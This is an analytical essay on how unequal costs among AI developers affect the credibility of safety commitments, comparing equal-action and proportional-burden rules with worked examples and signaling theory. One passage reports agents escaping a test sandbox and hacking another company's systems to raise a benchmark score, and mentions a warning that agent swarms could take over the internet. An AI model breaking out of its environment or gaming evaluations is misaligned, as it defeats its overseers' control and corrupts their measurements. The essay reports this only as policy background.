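# How burden-sharing among AI developers affects the credibility of their safety commitments

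## Why the same promise costs AI developers different amounts

A small number of companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and most of them have publicly promised to hold back in some way if those systems become dangerous. Such a promise is a safety commitment, in which a developer undertakes to do something, or to refrain from something, to reduce the risk from its AI. A commitment is credible to the extent that observers have reason to believe the developer will keep it when that means giving up money, time, computing power or competitive position. What the developer gives up is the burden, which varies enormously because some developers earn a hundred times as much as others and have models that are months ahead.

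Burden-sharing is an old subject in arms control and climate policy, where states of very different wealth have to agree on what each will give up. It became pressing for AI in 2026, when the heads of rival companies began to call for slower progress.

### Promises with a trigger

Many safety commitments are conditional. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes if-then commitments, under which a developer whose model has capability X must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are. In the primer's example, a model becomes able to coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights,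 the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once tests suggest that a model is close to having this capability.

People who disagree about the danger can agree on a promise to add protections if a model proves dangerous. Those who expect dangerous models soon get real protections, while those who never expect them give up little beyond the cost of testing. But a company makes this promise well before it has to pay for the protections, and the payment is likely to come due when the model is most valuable.

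OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" tier of its safety policy, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In 2026, it concluded that a model called Astra had crossed that threshold in cybersecurity and, according to Business Standard, said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Outsiders have to rely partly on trust when judging whether this partial delay honours the pledge to pause.

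Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares competition between AI developers to a standard puzzle in game theory. Two developers would both rather slow down together than race each other. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival slows down, the racer takes the market, and if the rival races, a developer that slows down falls behind. So both race, and each can see in advance that the other will. This makes a promise to slow down hard to believe, even from a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down.

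The textbook prisoners are identical, though, and AI developers are nothing like identical.

### How unequal the developers are

The leader is the developer with the most capable models, and followers are the developers behind it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a good claim to be the leader in late 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its revenue for the three months to the end of September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

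The best figures for comparing firms are the research firm Rhodium Group's September estimates, which appear in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Rhodium annualised them by scaling up recent monthly revenue to a full year. The last three firms in the table are Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The right-hand column shows a safety bill of $200 million a year as a share of each firm's revenue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year, to act as an outside evaluator.

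| Developer | Annualised revenue, September 2026 | Share that $200 million a year would take |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 0.5% |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 11% |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | 20% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 40% |

A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators, which would narrow the gap. Revenue estimates for the smallest developers are also uncertain. In *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article on a study by the research group Epoch AI, 张 puts DeepSeek's revenue at about $1 billion, which would halve the cost's share of that revenue to 20%. Even so, a cost that would be minor for Anthropic could determine whether DeepSeek stays in business.

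Computing power is just as uneven. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that in December 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Mistral, a mid-sized French developer, has since started running a site with 13,800 newer Nvidia chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). If each of those chips did the work of three H100s, the site would provide about 3.5% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

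The technical lead is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that in October 2026 the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, made by Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That estimate covers only cybersecurity. Leaders also keep some of their strongest models in-house for a while, so the full lead could well be longer.

A pause, however, costs a large developer more than a small one. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $110 million a day. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If Anthropic's split is similar, a complete halt to its research would idle about $55 million of computing a day, more than Mistral could lose. The true loss would be smaller, since Anthropic could use the idle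 chips to serve paying customers and stop renting the expensive short-term capacity that pushed it into an operating loss that quarter. But it would also give up some of its lead, a loss that its accounts would not show.

If-then commitments also burden developers unequally, even when the wording is the same for everyone, because the leader reaches the threshold first. For the next six or seven months, only the leader is bound by the commitment, while followers catch up with models that are not yet dangerous enough to trigger it.

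The same promise can require something different of an open-weight developer. Anthropic can keep the Carnegie Endowment's weapons promise with filters, monitoring and guarded servers. DeepSeek could keep it only by withholding the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek would then have to give up open release, which is how it reaches most of its users. According to an estimate that 张 reports, only about 8% of customer spending on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, and the rest goes to other companies that host them.

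It is also not obvious which firm is strongest. Anthropic leads on revenue. OpenAI led on computing power at the last full count, but Anthropic's computing budget is growing faster. A burden proportional to revenue would fall hardest on Anthropic, while one proportional to computing power might fall hardest on OpenAI.

### How the question became urgent in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and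 governance tools for pacing because, they wrote, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by the count Willison quotes. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. On the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, according to a rough tally that used LinkedIn for staff numbers. SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the developers wanted a neutral body to hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. The idea of identical rules for all thus entered the debate almost without argument.

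On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to advance drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident, with greater abilities, could within six to twelve months take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

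1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The other two steps are the expensive ones, and they depend on other people. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all developers slow down together, the leader keeps its lead.

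His rivals responded warmly but vaguely. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and said that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the essay as the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body, according to Business Standard. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. A developer can agree that the industry should slow down without committing to a share of the slowdown.

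President Trump rejected the idea within days. On September 13 he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, and the next day he called the warnings a hoax. His main argument was the contest with China, but The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His former AI adviser David Sacks instead criticized the idea as regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Trump's objection assumes that the burden of pacing would ruin the leading companies, while Sacks's assumes that pacing would entrench them.

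The White House later softened its position somewhat. By November, it had reached an accord that advocated steps similar to Amodei's first one, as he noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In the same piece, he proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves AI.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of this dispute is confusing because the participants were answering three different questions: whether the company means its promise, whether it will still want to keep that promise later if a rival is catching up or investors are losing patience, and whether everyone else accepts the rule as fair.

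Sacks wrote that if the companies found their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company that slowed down alone would certainly give evidence of its sincerity. But it would also knowingly enter a prisoner's dilemma, and its sincerity would not protect it if its competitors did not slow down too.

Even if Amodei's motives are sincere, Anthropic's finances make it uncertain how the company would treat a pause that lost it customers. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Nolan reports that its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by roughly $600 million.

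In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised the third. He was willing to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine. But sincerity does not answer Karpf's complaint that the call came from the company currently winning the race, and that the industry should not police itself.

The answers can also differ in other ways. A company may keep a promise it never meant, because inspectors are watching. Every firm may obey a rule that the smaller ones think was rigged against them, but the smaller firms may drop it as soon as they can.

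The central question is whether the strongest firm must accept the same restrictions as the others to be believed. An equal-action rule would make it do so, because such a rule requires or forbids the same type of action for every developer, however much each gives up. A proportional-burden rule scales what each developer must do to its resources, so that the sacrifices are comparable even though the actions differ. Under such a rule Anthropic would probably have to do more than DeepSeek, so a leader that accepts different restrictions is not necessarily sacrificing less than the others. It may still have trouble convincing a follower of that, because the follower can see what the leader does much more easily than what it gives up.

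## Equal and proportional rules compared with numbers

An example with two invented firms makes it easier to compare what a leader does with what it gives up. Firm L, the leader, has annual revenue of $60 billion and 100 units of research compute, the computing power used to build new models rather than serve customers. Firm F, the follower, has annual revenue of $2 billion and 10 units of research compute. F needs 180 days to match whatever L has just built. These are round numbers, but the revenues are close to those of Anthropic and Z.ai, and six months is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity.

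### What each rule holds equal

Let *a* be the action a rule requires of a firm, *B* the burden of that action and *R* the firm's resources. An equal-action rule makes *a* the same for L and F, while a proportional-burden rule makes *B*/*R* the same.

A rule can be both equal and proportional. "Cut research compute by 30%" gives L and F the same instruction and takes the same share of research compute from each. A rule can also be neither. A law might require a $50 million audit but exempt small firms such as F, using revenue and spending thresholds like those Anthropic (2026) proposed in June. L would then have to pay for an audit, and F would pay nothing.

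The proportional definition is less exact than it looks, because somebody has to choose *R*. Research compute, revenue and profit are all plausible choices, and the choice affects which developer counts as sacrificing more.

The table applies five rules to the two firms. The last rule uses assumed annual profits of $6 billion for L and $100 million for F.

| Rule | What L gives up | What F gives up | Effect on L's lead | Figures the rule needs |
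|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure: a $50 million audit | 0.08% of revenue | 2.5% of revenue | Frozen, or slightly wider if the cost slows F | None |
| Same delay: 60 days before a new model may help with research | 60 days' use of the model | 60 days' use of the model | Frozen at 180 days | Dates only |
| Same absolute cap: 20 units of research compute | 80% of its research compute | Nothing | Narrower: 10 to 1 becomes 2 to 1 | Research compute |
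| Same percentage cut: 30% of research compute | 30 units | 3 units | Ratio frozen at 10 to 1, while the gap falls from 90 units to 63 | Research compute, and a date to measure it from |
| Same share of profit: 10% | $600 million | $10 million | Depends on what slowing down costs each firm | Profit, and the profit lost through each restriction |

The first three are equal-action rules, but they distribute the burden very differently. Relative to revenue, the audit burdens F thirty times as much as L. The cap restricts only L, so it is harsher on the leader than a proportional rule would be. An equal-action rule may therefore favour the strongest firm or single it out, depending on what it requires to be equal.

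### Audits and delays

The audit's fixed price is the problem, and charging for each model instead would reduce the burden on F. If each audit costs $10 million, and L trains five new models a year while F trains one, L still pays $50 million but F pays only $10 million, or 0.5% of its revenue. A fully proportional charge of 0.1% of revenue would cost L $60 million and F $2 million. But $2 million buys a much less thorough audit, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a small company develops it. A better rule would probably scale the payment to revenue and the inspection to the danger, with L in effect paying for part of F's audit.

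The 60-day delay seems simpler. L finishes a model on day 0 and may use it for research from day 60. F matches the model on day 180 and may use its own version from day 240, so the lead is still 180 days.

L loses less research time than the length of the wait, since it can carry on working with its older models. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, the work L does during a wait of *w* days would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the net loss is *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. With a 60-day wait, L loses 20 days if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The loss is largest when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is presumably when somebody would want to slow it down. The loss is also larger for a firm that has handed more of its research to AI. If that firm is L, identical waits would narrow its lead in research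 even though the dates stay 180 days apart.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the firms are delaying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a rule under which American developers keep building but wait longer to release new models to the public. Chinese developers learn a good deal from publicly released American models, for instance by training on their outputs. ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If L holds a model back for an extra 60 days, F has to wait 60 days longer to learn from it, even if the rule does not apply to F. A release delay that binds only the leader might therefore leave the lead roughly unchanged. The estimate concerns two countries, however, and an American follower that does more of its own research would lose less from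 the delay.

### Caps and percentage cuts

Under the 20-unit cap, F can double its research compute and L cannot add any. If F's compute doubles every year, it will match L's after one year. L would then have accepted the same cap as F and lost its whole advantage in compute.

The 30% cut never does this. It leaves L with 70 units and F with 7, which narrows the gap from 90 units to 63 but keeps the ratio at 10 to 1. The ratio is the more informative measure of whether F has gained because, as ChinaTalk points out, each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds one step. L starts log₂(100/10), or about 3.3, steps ahead. It is still 3.3 steps ahead after both firms cut by 30%, but would be only one step ahead under the cap. If L alone made the 30% cut, it would lose only about half a step, so a leader can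 give up a lot of compute before a much smaller rival gets near it.

Measured in months, the shared cut may even lengthen L's lead. If research speed were proportional to compute, both firms would work at 70% of their old speed, and F would need about 257 days instead of 180 to reach L's current position. L would also have advanced less by then than it would have without the cut. Still, F has reason to notice that a seemingly even-handed cut keeps it in second place for longer.

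F could also object that the cut is proportional only in compute. Suppose that a unit costs $100 million a year. L's 30 units are then worth $3 billion, or 5% of its revenue, while F's 3 units are worth $300 million, or 15% of its revenue. A rule that took 5% of revenue from each firm in the form of compute would take only one unit from F. L would have 70 units left and F would have 9, a ratio of about 7.8 to 1. Both rules are proportional and differ only in the choice of *R*, but the second narrows L's lead while the first preserves the ratio.

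The date from which the cut is measured also matters. Suppose L had voluntarily moved 20 of its units to safety work a year earlier. A 30% cut in its remaining 80 units would leave it with 56, whereas it would have kept 70 if it had waited for the rule. A developer that expects a percentage cut therefore has a reason not to restrain itself beforehand.

### Equal shares of profit

A rule that takes the same share of profit comes closest to the idea of equal sacrifice, since profit is what the owners ultimately lose. It can also have the odd effect of extending L's lead over F. Under the 10% rule, L must give up $600 million and F $10 million. Suppose that each day of delay costs L $20 million and F $200,000. L then has to wait 30 days and F 50, so L's lead grows from 180 days to 200, although each firm has made the same sacrifice relative to its profit.

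With other numbers, L would wait longer. But no regulator would know the right numbers, because the cost of a day's delay depends on which customers would have left and what the next model would have earned. The firms can only guess, and they would have reason to guess in their own favour. Many AI developers also run at a loss, so a rule that each firm give up 10% of its profit would require no sacrifice from them. A regulator could use each company's value instead, but that changes with the stock market and with investors' expectations of the rule.

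### The White House accord: the same procedure

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The accord lists four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
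2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

Every signatory has accepted the same wording, so this is a procedural equal-action rule. It does not limit compute or impose any wait, and it would not reduce L's lead.

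Each company largely decides how much to spend on complying with the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. L could spend $200 million a year on outside evaluators or $2 million, and it would have an independent auditor either way. The burden might end up roughly proportional if the larger firms choose to buy deeper audits, but the accord doesn't require them to. An observer who learns that all six companies have complied with the third layer still knows very little about how thorough the audits were.

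The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which could eventually settle how deep an audit must go. They also accepted that lawmakers might later turn the four layers into law, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The accord is voluntary for now, though Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reported that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Democrats will have an opening to write binding rules when they take over Congress in 2027, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

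The six signatories, unlike F, are all very large companies, and for them an outside audit and a board committee are minor expenses. If Congress copied the four layers into a law for every developer and set a minimum standard for the audit, F would have to pay the fixed cost, which takes 2.5% of its revenue in the example.

### Amodei's waiting period: the same delay, perhaps

Amodei's outline for legislation, published on November 30, includes several more procedures, such as a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. The part that would directly slow research is a waiting period during which companies may not use a much more capable new model to improve later models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*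 reports that the aim is to keep AI's self-improvement from "accelerating out of control".

Whether a follower has to wait depends on the wording. The passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) would apply the wait to "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities", but it does not specify what the capabilities have to be greater than. If the comparison is with the best model in existence, F can match L's model on day 180 and start using its own the same day, because F has only caught up. If the comparison is with the firm's own previous model, F has to wait until day 240, because the wait then applies to any firm that makes a large jump.

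The first reading seems more likely. When Amodei announced a shorter wait that Anthropic will observe on its own, he described it as the same type of rule and applied it to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A model that only matches the frontier does not advance it. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) also describes the whole framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, so a developer far enough behind would be exempt under either reading.

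F would still face some restriction, because the rule applies to the model rather than to the company that made it. During those 60 to 90 days, nobody could use L's new model to improve a future frontier model, not even a rival that had bought access to it. So a follower that is only catching up could probably use its own new model at once but would have to wait to use the leader's. This interpretation is based on an outline, and a bill would have to make this explicit.

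On that reading, the rule has the same wording for all developers but in practice binds only the leader. L can use its new model on day 60 and F can use an equivalent on day 180, so L's head start falls to 120 days. L's lead in research progress shrinks by less. If the model makes research 50% faster, L loses 20 days with each generation, and a 180-day lead would last nine generations. American developers are closer together. Parekh relays Amodei's remark that they are rarely more than a few months apart, and at 20 days a generation, a two-month lead would disappear after three. The exemption would then end automatically, because F's next advance would be a new frontier model and F would have to wait too.

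The outline cannot both bind everyone equally and give followers room to catch up. Amodei wants to avoid a situation in which AI builds its successors faster than people can understand them. That could happen at F while F is still catching up, which is a good argument against exempting the follower. But if the wait applied to every large jump, it would protect L's lead, and F could reasonably say that the rule was protecting more than safety.

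Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled the wait of two to three months under the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In the median result, AI became able to fully automate AI research about two months later than it would have without the wait, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Both estimates are very uncertain. The delay is probably this small partly because research continues with older models during each wait. It would presumably be smaller still if the wait covered only models that advance the frontier significantly.

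### Research compute caps

Lifland welcomes the waiting period and would make it longer. Amodei also wants to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. Instead of that rule, Lifland would prefer a research compute cap, which limits the computing power a firm can use for AI research and development. The case for a cap is partly practical. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, divides pacing into limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards developers must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though he also considers them fairly easy to game.

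The best-developed proposal sets its cap as a percentage of each company's compute rather than an absolute limit like the 20 units in the example. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. These figures are tentative, and the safety share would start lower.

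If research takes up half of each firm's compute, L has 200 units in total and F has 20. The proposal would leave L with 10 units for capabilities research and F with 1, a cut of 90% for both. The ratio stays at 10 to 1 and the gap falls from 90 units to 9. The AI Futures Project points out that such a limit would apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. This is an advantage over rules that rely on an official's judgement. And because the 5% is a share of a company's total compute, a developer that moved compute to safety early would not end up worse off, as it would under a 30% cut in its current research.

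Equal percentages would still burden companies unequally. L would have to find customers for 140 units, up from 100, and F for 14, up from 10. A company that is good at selling products would find that fairly easy. Leicht mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion of shifting more of Meta's compute from research to serving users, and adds that cynics might note that Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. A developer such as DeepSeek, whose models mostly earn money for other companies that host them, would find it harder, although an American law would not apply to it.

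The publication requirement could matter more to the follower than the percentages. In estimating the policy's effects, the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research incidentally advances capabilities by as much as another 5% of compute would. That is worth 10 units for L and 1 for F. Because the results are public, each firm can use all 11. L then has the equivalent of 21 units and F has 12, so the ratio between them falls from 10:1 to less than 2:1. This is the most favourable case for F. It assumes that published work is as useful to a rival as to the firm that did it, but L would have good reason to keep its best methods out of any experiment it had to publish. Even so, a rule that sets the same percentages for everyone could help the follower a lot.

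An absolute cap would be a blunter tool. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some evidence on how much research it would prevent. The paper catalogues 36 innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the experiments that first introduced them. A limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of these innovations. L could therefore lose 80% of its compute and keep considerably more than 20% of its discoveries, which makes the cap's burden on L smaller than the table suggests.

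Barnett acknowledges that the evidence has limits. He left out failed experiments and could not include the leading developers' closed models. His data also come from a time when people did nearly all the research. AI now does a growing share of it, and running AI researchers takes compute, so a cap today would probably prevent more. The compute used to develop new techniques was also roughly doubling each year, so a fixed cap would become stricter over time.

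Barnett distinguishes a cap on the calculations a firm may perform in a given period from a cap on the hardware it may own, and the difference matters for L and F too. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of calculations, but some of those still had to be tested on a great many chips at once. F never had enough chips for such work. L does, and could do it under a cap on calculations but not under a cap on hardware.

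As an alternative to the compute limits, the AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. Unlike Amodei's proposal, this rule would clearly bind a follower, because it depends on a model's age rather than on how the model compares with others. It might still help F. L would have to use the model it finished 270 days ago, which would very likely be on the market by then. If L lets rivals use that model for research, F can use it too, instead of its own 270-day-old model, which is only as good as what L had 450 days ago. Both firms would then have accepted the same delay, but L would have lost its advantage in research tools while keeping its advantage in compute.

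In the longer run the group would prefer to limit risk directly, for example by requiring each company to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The ceiling would be the same for every company, but the work needed to stay under it would depend on how dangerous the company's models are. L would probably have to do a great deal and F very little, whatever their revenues. If F built something dangerous, it would have to do as much as L, even with a small budget.

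### Redirecting resources instead of cutting them

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a version of pacing that does not fix any amount in advance. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to spreading existing AI more widely, by serving customers and building applications, or to making further automated research safer. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

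The threshold is the same for everyone, so this is an equal-action rule, but L would almost certainly cross the threshold first. How much L gives up depends on how much compute it has to move, which the proposal doesn't specify. If L moved 30 of its 100 units to serving customers while F stayed below the threshold, L would have 70 units of research compute to F's 10, and the ratio would fall to 7 to 1. L would have given up a large amount of research compute and F none, but L would also earn money from the 30 units, so it might lose little revenue this year or even gain some.

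IFP also wants any such policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies. Its proposal does this reasonably well, because a firm that has stayed out of the riskiest research has no compute to move out of it. But a competitor may already have gained from doing that research. If L crossed the threshold months ago and F deliberately stayed below it, L keeps what it learned even if it moves its compute now. To undo that advantage, the rule would have to require more of L than of F even after both had stopped.

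## What a costly restriction reveals about a firm's intentions

When a developer pays for an audit or postpones a model, rivals and regulators have to guess whether it cares about safety or only wants to look as if it does. Economists have had a theory of such guesses since the 1970s, and it reveals a weakness in equal-action rules. Every developer can follow the same rule while observers learn almost nothing about the intentions of the richest.

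### Why the cost has to differ

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. A productive applicant is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Anyone can acquire education, which in this model makes nobody more productive. Each unit of education costs an unproductive applicant 1, in money and effort, but a productive one only ½. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else.

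An unproductive applicant who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − *y\**, compared with 1 for not meeting it, and so won't meet it if *y\** is more than 1. A productive applicant who meets it ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, which is more than 1 as long as *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. Everyone would meet a requirement of half a unit, and nobody would meet a requirement of three units.

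Education lets an employer tell productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the education was. Extra expense can also be wasted. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the productive applicants worse off, even though the employer could already tell the groups apart at 1.1.

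For AI, the two groups are careful firms, which would give up something for safety even if nobody were watching, and careless firms, which would not. Customers, recruits and regulators are in the employer's position because they reward firms they believe to be careful. If a careful firm and a careless firm of the same size postpone similar models, they lose about the same revenue. But the careful firm also gets the safety it wanted, and it may already have the staff and monitoring that the rule requires. The restriction is therefore less of a burden for the careful firm, so a firm's willingness to accept it can be evidence that the firm is careful.

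Spence distinguishes signals, which job applicants can choose, from traits outside their control, such as age, which he calls indices. A developer's size is an index, at least in the short run. A useful test of whether Anthropic is careful therefore compares it with a hypothetical careless firm that has the same revenue and models. Comparing what Anthropic and DeepSeek can afford does not help, because everyone already knows that Anthropic is richer.

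Spence assumes that job applicants do not build reputations for honesty, because they are numerous and rarely return to the market. The leading AI developers are few and make promises repeatedly, so observers can also look at what happened to their earlier promises.

### How much an acceptance should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this more exact. Suppose an observer initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless, as if it were drawn from 100 firms with 50 of each kind. If 90% of the careful firms and 80% of the careless ones accept a restriction that costs them little, 45 careful and 40 careless firms accept, so an accepting firm has a 53% chance of being careful. If 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones accept a costlier restriction, 40 careful and 10 careless firms accept, and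 the chance is 80%.

| Rule | Careful firms that accept | Careless firms that accept | Chance a firm is careful if it accepts | Chance a firm is careful if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Expensive | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Almost universal | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |

In general, the observer multiplies the odds that the firm is careful by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is 1.125 for the cheap rule and 4 for the expensive one. A sceptic who gives a firm a 20% chance of being careful would move to 50% after it accepted the expensive rule and to 22% after it accepted the cheap one. David Sacks and an Anthropic employee could therefore both reason correctly about the same sacrifice by the company and still disagree, because they started with different estimates of how likely it was to be careful.

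Accepting a dozen cheap rules is probably weaker evidence of a firm's intentions than accepting one expensive rule, because a careless firm that accepts one cheap rule for the sake of its image will probably accept the other eleven for the same reason. If each acceptance were independent evidence, the dozen would be about as strong as the expensive rule, since 1.125 to the twelfth power is slightly more than 4.

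The last row of the table gives the strongest argument for a rule that everyone accepts. Observers learn hardly anything when a firm accepts it, but their confidence in a firm that refuses drops from 50% to 9%. The White House accord may work this way. None of the signatories proved much by signing, but if Google had stayed out, people would reasonably have asked why.

Refusing a restriction suggests carelessness only when similar firms have accepted it. A firm behind the leaders might turn down a $50 million audit because it cannot afford one. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, but there was no common pause for Meta to refuse. Meta's choice was therefore much weaker evidence of carelessness than refusing to sign the accord would have been.

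### One audit, two firms

The invented firms L and F, with revenues of $60 billion and $2 billion, show where size comes in. Let *V* be what a firm gains from appearing careful, *S* the value that it places on the safety itself, and *C* the cost of the restriction. The firm accepts if *V* + *S* is at least *C*. For a careless firm *S* is zero, so the restriction separates careful from careless firms only if

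*V* < *C* ≤ *V* + *S*.

Below this range even a careless firm accepts for the sake of its reputation, and above it even a careful firm refuses.

Suppose that *V* is 1% of revenue and that a careful firm's *S* is 3%. The informative range for F is then $20 million to $80 million. The $50 million audit falls inside this range, so F accepts it only if F is careful, and observers can infer F's intentions from its decision. The range for L is $600 million to $2.4 billion, so L accepts the same audit whether it is careful or not. L would have to accept a restriction that costs more than twelve times as much for observers to learn anything about its intentions.

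A proportional-burden rule can solve this, but only if the share is large enough. A charge of 2.5% of revenue would cost L $1.5 billion and F $50 million, and it would separate careful from careless firms at both sizes. A charge of 0.1% would be so small that any firm would pay it. The rule also depends on *V* growing in proportion to revenue. If regulators are deciding whether to restrict the leader, its reputation could easily be worth more than 1% of its revenue, so a convincing sacrifice would have to be larger.

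To be believed, the leader has to accept a restriction that a careless firm of its own size would turn down. This doesn't have to be the same restriction the follower accepts. A rule that imposes the same restriction on both can also meet this requirement if it is demanding enough, as a deep percentage cut in research compute probably would be.

This reasoning assumes that the restriction burdens one firm less than another mainly because that firm cares more about safety. A firm might also find a pause easy to accept because its next model is not ready, it has too few chips, or its lead is so long that nobody will catch up before the pause ends. Observers who ignore these reasons will overestimate how much the firm cares about safety.

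### Paying now and paying for a broken promise

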